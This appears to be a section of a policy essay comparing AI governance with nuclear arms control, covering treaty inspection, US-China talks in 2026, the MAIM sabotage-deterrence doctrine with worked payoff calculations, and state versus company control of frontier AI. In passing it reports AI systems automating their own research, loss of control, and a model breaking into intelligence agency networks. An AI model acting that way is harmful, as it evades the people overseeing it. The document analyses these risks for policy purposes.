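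His conclusion depends on preparations that governments had not finished in 2023 and still have not, above all a secure way to check what a chip has computed without exposing the owner's secrets. It also assumes that dangerous abilities will keep coming from huge training runs. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty built on chip limits, see early signs that this is changing as models gain ability by doing more computing when they answer.

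Afina and Lewis think the whole nuclear model is wrong for AI because software leaves no physical traces for inspectors to find. They prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration for product releases, and an international panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI Frontiers published a similar argument that uses civil aviation and telecommunications bodies as models.

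Afina and Lewis's Chatham House argument is right about the traces but covers chips only briefly. Their claim that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI has also become less convincing since the break-in at Hugging Face. They and Baker are partly addressing different problems. Baker's inspectors would look for new frontier training, while Afina and Lewis worry about containing AI in general, which no one has shown how to do. A treaty could detect new frontier training and still leave capable open-weight models widely available.

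### What the inspectors would have to know

The IAEA's statute puts efficiency, technical competence and integrity first in hiring, then asks for a reasonable spread of nationalities. The agency mostly recruits inspectors with degrees in physics, chemistry or engineering and several years of nuclear work. New inspectors take a months-long introductory course that includes practice at nuclear sites. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, has taught inspectors to measure nuclear material since the 1970s. States can refuse individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones.

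An AI inspectorate could copy the recruitment rules and the course, but the syllabus would be much harder to write. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to tell from records and physical access whether chips were training a new model or only running an old one. They would also have to read a developer's code, estimate how much computing a run would need, and recognise a training method that was missing from an approved list, which is a research judgement. The physics of uranium has not changed since 1957, so a nuclear inspector who trained ten years ago can still do the work, but someone who left AI research two years ago might miss an important new technique.

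Most people who know enough to inspect AI developers work for those companies, where they earn far more in pay and shares than an international civil servant. National testing bodies compete for the same people. Developers would also have reason to fear that a skilled inspector could remember their methods and pass them to a rival. The International Atomic Energy Agency manages a milder version of this problem with confidentiality rules and escorts. For AI, equipment that reports only whether a training run complied could partly solve it, but someone on each side would still have to understand the equipment well enough to trust it.

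### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Rivals have sometimes helped each other with nuclear safety without a treaty requiring it. Jeffrey Ding compared American efforts to help the Soviet Union, and later Russia, with American efforts to help China. Coded locks for warheads were an early success. In the 1990s American and Russian laboratories worked together for years to secure and account for nuclear material. A smaller exchange with Chinese laboratories broke down at the end of that decade, when American politicians accused China of stealing weapons secrets.

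Hatz reports Ding's explanation that sharing complicated technology requires more trust. Much AI safety work seems complicated in this way. A thorough test for hacking ability reveals what the tester knows about hacking, and sharing the results reveals what the model can do. Washington and Beijing could more easily exchange simpler things, such as a format for reporting incidents or a general account of how each side tests models before release.

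### The talks in late 2026

American and Chinese officials have chosen roughly these simpler subjects. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start new AI safety talks. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's visit to Washington in September they agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for both. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement. It compares them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to prevent accidents and misreadings.

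A hotline could be useful if, say, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid and Washington needed to explain that nobody had ordered it. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* observed that a hotline's usefulness depends on details the governments had not announced, such as what counts as an incident and who answers. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

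When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two countries had made a similar statement in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise limits what companies build. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it.

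UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that he is about to leave office after ten years, so a successor will inherit the deadline. The Secretary-General cannot bind states, and the Security Council can do little against the wishes of the two leading AI powers, because both have a veto.

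MIRI sketches a gradual route to its treaty that gives a rough measure of how far these talks have come. The two governments would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking the chips and research in their own countries. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. By early December 2026 the governments had agreed to open a channel but had announced neither the promise nor the warnings. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

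## Deterrence between states racing to build advanced AI

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty may still try to deter each other from racing to build advanced AI. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains, and nuclear strategists spent the Cold War working out how to do this. The best-known proposal for AI is named after their doctrine but works quite differently.

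### Mutual assured destruction

The Cold War doctrine, mutual assured destruction (MAD), has three steps:

1. Each side keeps some nuclear weapons that a surprise attack cannot destroy, such as missiles on submarines at sea.
2. Those weapons could devastate the attacker, who knows that the victim would almost certainly fire them and that enough would get through.
3. Striking first therefore gains nothing, and neither side has to hurry in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons.

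In 1953 Robert Oppenheimer compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other "only at the risk of his own life". Kluth applies this comparison to the AI race in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

MAD also relies on facts so obvious that people seldom mention them. Wildeford and Delaney list several in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*: a nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who ordered it, and warheads do not launch themselves. MAD also deters only the use of nuclear weapons, so each side remains free to own them.

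### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would deter states from building superintelligence at all. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it could destroy them. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it finishes.

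A state would first have to detect a project of this kind. The clearest example the three give is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people and designs its own successors. The state would then threaten to wreck the project. The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. If every state expects this, none gains by rushing to build superintelligence, because a rival will wreck the project before it succeeds.

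Hendrycks and colleagues present much of this as what great powers would do anyway, and their advice is mostly about keeping it under control. They recommend that governments tell each other which projects would provoke them, agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and not fortify them.

Under MAIM, a state would attack a rival's AI project before it could do harm, whereas under MAD it threatens to retaliate afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) acknowledges this difference and compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Such sabotage is a better precedent than MAD, but a less encouraging one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear work and American cyber operations against Iran and North Korea. Germany and Iran had no bomb, and North Korea,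 which had a few, kept them. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme even when it alone had nuclear weapons. MAIM would require such attacks, or a believable threat of them, between two countries that can already destroy each other's cities.

### The deterrence condition

A small calculation shows how much the threat has to achieve. Suppose a state is considering a dash for superintelligence. With probability p a rival sabotages the project and the state loses L. Otherwise the dash succeeds and the state gains G. If holding back costs nothing, the state refrains when

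p × L > (1 − p) × G, which means p > G / (G + L)

With L = 1 and G = 4, p must exceed 4/5, so a threat that works three times out of four would not deter.

To sabotage the dash, the rival must notice it in time, decide to act, and succeed. If these are independent, p is the product of their probabilities. The numbers here are invented to illustrate how quickly p falls.

| Situation | Rival notices in time | Rival acts | Sabotage works | p |
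|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Poor detection, or hidden data centres | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Computing dispersed over many sites | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Progress twice as fast | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Deterrence holds only in the starting case. At 90 per cent for each link, p would be 0.73, which is also too low. The last row assumes that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of missing a year-long dash, and that its chance of noticing is the same every month. If the dash takes six months, the chance of missing it rises to the square root of 0.05, or 22 per cent.

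Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute the two middle rows. They point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These were fair points about 2025, but a government planning a dash would try to change those conditions.

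The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back. If it loses B, it refrains only when p exceeds (G + B) / (G + L). With B = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and once B reaches L, no threat of sabotage is enough. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in effect say that B equals L, because a state loses its programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should cover only the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state could then give up the recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry. This makes B small if the state believes that its rivals are holding back too, but if it expects them to go ahead, B includes the loss from coming second.

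The required chance of detection is much lower under other assumptions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development and monitor each other. If one catches the other cheating, it resumes racing rather than resorting to sabotage. In the main example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret dash 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it fails, so the same formula gives a required detection chance of 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. The requirement is low because the pause is worth nearly as much as winning, which people who expect superintelligence to give the winner a decisive advantage would deny. Cheating would still succeed about two times in three at that level of detection, but deterrence holds because a failed attempt loses more than twice what a successful one gains.

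Gan also models how a pause becomes harder to enforce as chips accumulate, because a country that starts cheating later can move faster. In the model, a follower six months behind the paused leader would need 12 months to overtake it if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years, even though the visible gap is still six months. Detecting the cheating in less time takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. The 19-month figure depends on invented payoffs and costs, but the time available for detection shrinks whatever their values, as long as computing power keeps growing.

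### The missing red line

Missiles in flight are hard to mistake for anything else, but AI research becomes automated gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a state could move towards fully automating it in steps too small to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier does not help much, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, and developers themselves cannot predict how good their next model will be. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspection rights, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

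Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work even when the red line is vague. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Governments could define the line for AI more precisely as they talked. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

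The example of cyberattacks on infrastructure is weaker than it looks. A national blackout is obvious when it happens, and only how severe it must be to cross the line is vague. But people outside an AI company can't easily see how much of its research is done by machines. Even for insiders, there may be no particular day when the line is crossed. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, for example, has grown rapidly with no obvious threshold.

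MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. This makes violations easier to spot, but it gives up far more of AI's benefits, which raises B.

### What sabotage achieves

Even successful sabotage may only delay a rival's AI project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if someone tampers with the model. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

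Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM might not stop a determined rival. They argue that it would still slow the rival down and force it to spend money on protection, and that the rival would reveal its intentions if it fortified its data centres and refused to talk. They hope for some years of delay, during which states could build a more stable system with inspections. The delay would be valuable only if governments used it. Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor delayed Iraq's nuclear programme but did not end it.

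If p cannot rise, a state can try to raise L instead. With p at 0.8, L must exceed a quarter of G, so deterring a dash for a prize worth 40 requires threatening a loss above 10, ten times the value of the project in the first example. MIRI points out that this means attacking things other than AI projects, so the state is threatening punishment instead of threatening to make the dash fail, and punishment is much more likely to end in war.

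### A prize that grows

G will probably rise above 4, because the last step to superintelligence looks closer and more valuable as models improve. In the table's starting case, where p is 0.86, deterrence fails once G passes 6.

Wildeford and Delaney think the gain from winning the race, G, may be smaller than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes, because the leader might be only months ahead and rivals could steal its model weights. Nuclear-armed submarines might also remain safe from an AI-assisted attack. If so, a dash for advanced AI is less tempting, but a rival also has less reason to risk a war to stop it.

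Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of losing control of superintelligence won't deter everyone the way fear of nuclear war did. A state that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway faces the same risk of disaster whether it races or waits, so only the difference between winning and losing affects its choice. A state considering a nuclear attack, by contrast, could avoid retaliation by not attacking.

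The result depends on each side expecting its rival to go ahead. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a large enough shared danger makes restraint stable, because the two sides choose before the race has begun. Sabotage also has an advantage over a shared disaster as a deterrent, because the harm falls on the racer. Tan looks for the same property in another remedy, which is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm.

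### The pressure to strike first

MAD calms a crisis because a country that waits can still retaliate, whereas under MAIM a country that waits may lose the chance to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how this could lead to a spiral in which each side suspects that the other is about to attack its data centres and sees an advantage in going first. Rehman and colleagues call the likely result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better cyber defence could make things worse, because if hacking no longer works, missiles are the only threat left.

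Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since great powers feared each other's breakthroughs long before MAIM. But a doctrine under which both governments prepare sabotage and expect it may make them quicker to use it. The victim might also not accept the attack as legitimate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

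Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would disperse, conceal and harden its own so that an attack would not be worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of either winning the race or restricting it. This is closer to the real logic of MAD, which depended on forces that could survive an attack.

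The disagreement over hardening data centres stems from different views of how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small, uneven steps, with no moment at which one country could take control of the world. If so, protected data centres are harmless and MAIM is a needless provocation. But if AI that improves itself could turn a lead of a few months into dominance, a state planning a dash for superintelligence would want hardened data centres. Mazarr also predicted a series of separate dangerous incidents, some involving loss of control. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits that prediction, but it doesn't show whether a sudden jump could follow.

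### Judging how close a rival is

Both sides of this argument want better intelligence. Mazarr thinks tracking AI progress will come to matter more than reports on foreign armed forces. Satellites can find data centres, and customs records can help count chips, but neither reveals a better training method. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, according to AI Frontiers. DeepSeek had used far less computing power than American companies, which it attributed to better algorithms.

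An intelligence agency needs people who could have built the AI they are looking for. They would have to tell from chip purchases, power use, intercepted messages or a stolen training log whether a data centre was serving customers or automating research. They would also have to allow for deception, because a state close to a breakthrough would try to look slow. The spying itself creates suspicion, since the files that show how far a rival has got would often help the spy's own country catch up.

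Good detection is not enough if it also produces false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is making a dash. An agency's analysts would catch 90 per cent of real dashes, but they would also raise the alarm in 10 per cent of the cases where nothing was happening. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

About two alarms in three would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit ordinary data centres in a nuclear-armed country. If analysts wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary data centres instead of 10 per cent, about five alarms in six would be correct.

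## Whether the state should own or command advanced AI

Deterrence and treaties are meant to restrain rival states, but a government also has to decide how much control it wants over the AI companies in its own country. The United States chose to own its nuclear weapons technology, but private companies built and ran much of the Manhattan Project. Anyone who wants to repeat the project would need to understand how that arrangement worked.

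### How the United States owned the bomb

After the Army took charge of the atomic project in 1942, General Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to make the plutonium because it had long designed and built its own explosives factories. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, he told its executives that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. DuPont's engineers reviewed the research for a week and thought regular production in 1945 was unlikely, but the company agreed. Its leaders feared that people would again accuse them of profiting from war, so the government paid DuPont's costs plus a fee of only one dollar. The government also took all the patents and covered DuPont against losses. DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, and the university scientists who had led the research had to accept a smaller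 role.

So the state owned the plant and decided what it was for, while a company ran it. This worked partly because DuPont did not want to be in the bomb business. In September 1945 it was already asking Groves to find a replacement, and it later turned down the Secretary of War's plea to stay. When the government wanted new reactors in 1950, DuPont's president asked for a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required them. An AI company is in a very different position, because the models a government might want to take over are its whole business.

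The Manhattan Project had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944, but Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, points out that far more passed through it. At the Hanford construction site, about a fifth of the workers left every month. He estimates that some 485,000 people, or about one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945, and that the project had hired about 610,000 by the end of 1946. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, and total spending reached $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, according to figures from an official history that a reader posted under his article. Brookings divides the cost up to the end of the war by the four bombs produced by then, which gives about $5 billion per bomb in 1996 prices.

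The U.S. Congress then turned wartime control into a peacetime monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the fissile material and was the only body that could make atomic weapons or authorise others to make them. It could make them only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and could deliver them to the armed forces only on the president's order. The act barred patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, and it cancelled existing ones and compensated their owners. Companies needed a licence to use atomic energy commercially, and the AEC could grant one only after reporting to Congress on the likely social and economic effects and waiting 90 days.

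The secrecy rules went further than anything Congress had passed before. They covered "restricted data", which meant nearly all information about making nuclear weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power. Someone who passed on such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that this information was "born classified", meaning that it became secret as soon as anyone produced it, without an official's decision, even if a private inventor had produced it without government money. An early draft would have restricted only technology and left basic science free, but Congress found the two too difficult to separate. The same difficulty would arise with AI, where a paper on how to train models more efficiently is both science and a production method.

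The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own and run reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel. Congress allowed private ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium only in 1964, in a law that expressly preserved the AEC's power to regulate them, according to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile. The state kept ownership of nuclear weapons while licensing private power stations, which was possible because officials could tell the two apart. A single AI model can serve both military and civilian purposes, so Congress could not divide the AI industry in the same way.

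### What secrecy achieved

One argument for a state project is that it could keep dangerous knowledge from rivals. In February 1939 Leo Szilard began asking physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their results on fission. The effort failed that year, mainly because communication with the French group was poor and some American physicists saw no need for it. In 1940 Szilard and others held back several papers, and by June the physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that reviewed papers on fission before publication. The scientists organized this themselves after the US government's uranium committee showed no interest in controlling information.

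One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor to slow neutrons so that they split more uranium. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. But a correct measurement may not have been enough, given how far Germany was from industrial production. Katja Grace's mixed verdict on Szilard's efforts seems right. A small group of scientists did keep an important result from a rival, but only once the journals and most of the other researchers cooperated. AI companies have thousands of researchers who move between competing employers, which makes such cooperation much harder.

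Toby Ord bases his warning about leaks on the Soviet spies who got past security at the Manhattan Project, which the government itself ran. Even with their help, the Soviet Union needed about 600,000 people to build its first bomb, tested in 1949, according to estimates Wellerstein has seen. The American project hired roughly as many. Using stolen model weights would take no such effort, so a government AI project would depend on secrecy more than the Manhattan Project did.

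Government networks may not be a safe place for the weights either. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the head of the National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

Secrecy also made the Manhattan Project less efficient and perhaps less safe. Civilian science administrators had introduced "compartmentalisation", under which people learned only what they needed for their own task, to convince the military that scientists could keep secrets. Groves enforced it strictly. Quist finds that it caused a significant delay at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge. A secret AI project would run a similar risk, because researchers who don't know what their colleagues are training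 can't warn them if it looks dangerous.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long memo predicting that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build superintelligence. He thought it insane to expect the government to leave the job to a start-up. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote. He did not expect outright nationalisation, and suggested that the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Lockheed Martin does.

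The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed its "Manhattan Project-like program" the same year, also wanted to work through private companies. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms, and the Pentagon to give AI top priority in defence supply. This nearly reverses DuPont's bargain, because the companies would receive public money and keep the technology. The physicist Max Tegmark responded that "an AGI race is a suicide race", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. His objection to racing would apply equally to a state-owned project.

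In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363, in which he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project (Common Dreams, 2026). The programme is much more modest. It directs the Energy Department to link its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, on which researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The order provides no money, so the programme depends on funding from Congress. In December 2025 the department announced about $320 million for the first projects, including a shared cloud system and a group of laboratories building scientific models, and signed cooperation agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. The order called for a first working demonstration within 270 days, by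 August 2026.

By Epoch AI's estimate, the $320 million is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every three days in the third quarter of 2026. The Genesis Mission may help American science a good deal, but it does not give the government a frontier model or any power over the companies that have one.

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, proposes public ownership in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* He suggests that Anthropic's owners sell the company to the European Union instead of offering shares to the public, because the EU has shown a commitment to regulation and safety. He admits that the idea sounds outlandish. By his account, some people think the share sale could raise a trillion dollars or more, roughly five times the EU's annual budget. The US government, which has already put export controls on Anthropic's models, would hardly let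 a foreign government have them, and the staff could resign.

Price is a serious obstacle to state ownership in any country. In 1946 the US government took over nuclear facilities that it had already paid for, and private firms had little to lose. Investors have paid for frontier AI, and the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

### Thompson's case against company vetoes

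The argument over who should control AI became concrete in early 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The best-known defence of the government's position is *Anthropic and Alignment*, which Ben Thompson published in Stratechery, his newsletter on technology and business.

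Thompson calls international law fake because no one has the power to enforce it against strong states. Nuclear weapons change what states can do to each other, since the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons. If he is right, Thompson argues, Anthropic is building a power base that might rival the US military, which no government would tolerate. Thompson thinks that unless the company leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, it can expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

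This argument applies only if AI becomes comparable in power to nuclear weapons, and Thompson accepts that today's models are not nearly that powerful. So the argument might justify preparing for a future conflict, but it does little to justify punishing a company now.

The claim that a company builds a rival power by setting terms is weaker. Refusing to sell something for a particular use is different from using it oneself. DuPont refused to keep making plutonium for the government, and the government accepted this. Thompson could fairly answer that DuPont left its plants behind and never claimed a say over how the bombs were used, whereas Anthropic keeps its models and wanted such a say. That makes Anthropic an awkward supplier, but a contract clause is far from enough to make it a military rival.

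Thompson also leaves out other choices, though he mentions one himself when he writes that the dispute was arguably ending as it should, with the Pentagon replacing Anthropic's models with another company's. Elsewhere he argues that other developers will always build competing models and that freely available ones make the world safer. If so, no single company is likely to hold the kind of power that he thinks a state would have to crush.

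Erik Torenberg (2026) makes the argument more vividly in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published on the website of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He imagines that a private company has built the atomic bomb in 1945 and offers Truman bombs that disarm themselves near cities, while keeping unrestricted bombs for itself. Torenberg admits that the right response is not obvious, but he thinks anyone who objects to government control must explain why someone else deserves the power more. This is a fair demand, but the story seems convincing mostly because the company is the only seller, the product has only one use and the country is at war. If a second company had been selling unrestricted bombs, Truman could have bought those instead.

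### A prediction or a justification

Thompson's essay can be read as a forecast of what governments do when a company becomes powerful enough, or as an argument that they are right to do it. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for more oversight of AI, thinks Thompson slides from the forecast to the argument. Governments often crush rivals, but that doesn't make it acceptable. Thompson says he does not want Anthropic destroyed, but he also writes that might makes right and that Anthropic must "align itself with that reality", which is advice as well as a forecast.

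Wiblin adds that the forecast does not explain the government's conduct. A government that feared private nuclear weapons would have regulated all the leading AI companies, protected their designs from theft and asked Congress for new laws. The Pentagon instead punished one company over a contract and signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI. Wiblin recorded this in March, before the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which look more like the actions of a government that considers the technology itself dangerous. Thompson's forecast of growing control has held up better than his forecast that a company must submit or be destroyed if it resists, since Anthropic has so far neither submitted nor been destroyed.

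A justification needs a reason why the government's power is legitimate, and Thompson relies on Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, for one. Luckey argues that even a simple rule such as "do not target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and that elected leaders should decide this rather than company executives. Wiblin accepts this as a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but not as a reason to force a company to sell, because democracy also protects people's right to refuse work they think is wrong. Luckey makes a strong case that elected leaders should command the armed forces, but this leaves open whether companies must supply them.

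### Patel's reply

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, agrees that the Pentagon could reasonably have refused to buy from Anthropic, because no military should give a supplier a switch that turns off its equipment, but he objects to the threat to ruin the company. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* he gives three reasons why the nuclear comparison does not support government control.

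Patel first objects that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation. Nobody thought the importance of the Industrial Revolution entitled governments to seize any factory they liked. Countries instead banned or regulated particular dangerous products, and Patel would do the same for AI by banning destructive uses such as cyberattacks. But nuclear weapons were also a product of industrialisation, and the United States took ownership of the fissile material and the plants rather than only regulating the weapons' use. The history Patel cites therefore suggests that a free society may nationalise the most dangerous part of an industry and leave most of it alone, if it can identify where the dangerous part begins.

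Patel also points out that the Pentagon could turn to about half a dozen other companies. This is his best argument against Thompson, though he acknowledges that it depends on competition. He agrees that if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead looked insurmountable, it should not be private, but he expects many competitors. The disagreement is therefore largely about how AI will develop, and evidence could shift it. Open-weight models that trail the leaders by about half a year support Patel's view, while an AI system that improved itself fast enough to leave every competitor behind would support Thompson's.

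Competition also limits what a company can achieve by refusing. Patel expects that within about a year of any refusal, somebody else will sell the government a model good enough for mass surveillance. He concludes that only laws and political norms can prevent such surveillance.

His remaining reason is that nobody is qualified to oversee the development of superintelligence, and that the Pentagon and the White House are no exception. He illustrates the danger with the cost of having AI watch every security camera in the United States. There are about 100 million of them. A model that looked at one image from each camera every ten seconds would process about 3.15 million images per camera each year. At 1,000 tokens (the small units in which a model handles data) per image and 10 cents per million tokens, the bill is

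100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 × ($0.10 / 1 million) ≈ $31.5 billion a year

Patel assumes that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold each year, so the same surveillance would cost about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. The calculation leaves out the cost of collecting the footage, much of it from private owners, and the tenfold fall may not continue. Even so, it illustrates his worry that AI could let governments watch everyone, which they have lacked the staff to do.

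This argument shows that government control is dangerous, but not that company control is safer. Patel acknowledges this, and says he does not know how to design regulation that a would-be despot could not abuse. Private ownership may not protect much either. He notes that the government controls permits for the power stations that data centres need, enforces competition law and holds contracts with the cloud companies on which AI developers depend.

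### Command without ownership

With those levers, a government can command an AI company without buying it. Commanding a company costs less than owning it and leaves its engineers in place, but the government can only stop or redirect what the company chooses to build.

| Arrangement | Who owns the technology | Who runs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State plant with a company operator | The state | A contractor | DuPont at Hanford |
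| Licensed industry | Companies | Companies, under published rules | Power reactors after 1954 |
| State-funded race | Companies | Companies, under contract | The 2024 commission's proposal |
| Public purchase | A government | The existing staff, if they stay | Daalder's proposal for Anthropic |
| Emergency orders | Companies | Companies, until an official intervenes | The June 2026 export controls |

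Emergency orders are the arrangement the United States has actually used for frontier models. They are quick, but the government does not have to explain them publicly or apply them equally, so they are the easiest to misuse. Licensing is slower but gives companies rules they can challenge in court. Patel fears that vague terms such as "autonomy risk" would let an administration ban any model trained to refuse its requests. His concern applies to emergency orders too, probably more strongly, because the government can issue them without defining any such term.

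### One person's decision

State ownership would also raise the question of who in the state decides. The US president can order a nuclear launch alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, this power, called sole authority, rests largely on policy tradition, although people often cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The National Security Council first wrote it down in 1948, when no other country had the bomb, so the need to answer an attack within minutes cannot have been the original reason for it.

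Gibbons compares the power of AI company heads to the US president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons, and thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about concentrated power. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. People have similar doubts about company heads. One of Sam Altman's former colleagues told another that Altman should not have his "finger on the button". DT Next's *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World’s Weirdest Men?* (2026) includes a thought experiment in which the heads of Boeing, Lockheed and other arms manufacturers control the Cold War arsenal.

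A president who believes that missiles are on their way may have minutes to decide whether to launch, while a company takes weeks or months to test a model before release. Any case for letting one person order a launch therefore does not apply to a release, and requiring a second approval would do little harm. Gibbons wants oversight rules that cover every developer, which would provide that approval without government ownership.

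Nationalisation could concentrate power further by giving the president the company head's power as well. Trump said in September 2026 that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ, according to Common Dreams. Congress could write a law that divided the power, but the 1946 Act is not an encouraging model because it set up a commission and still left the final say over weapons with the president.

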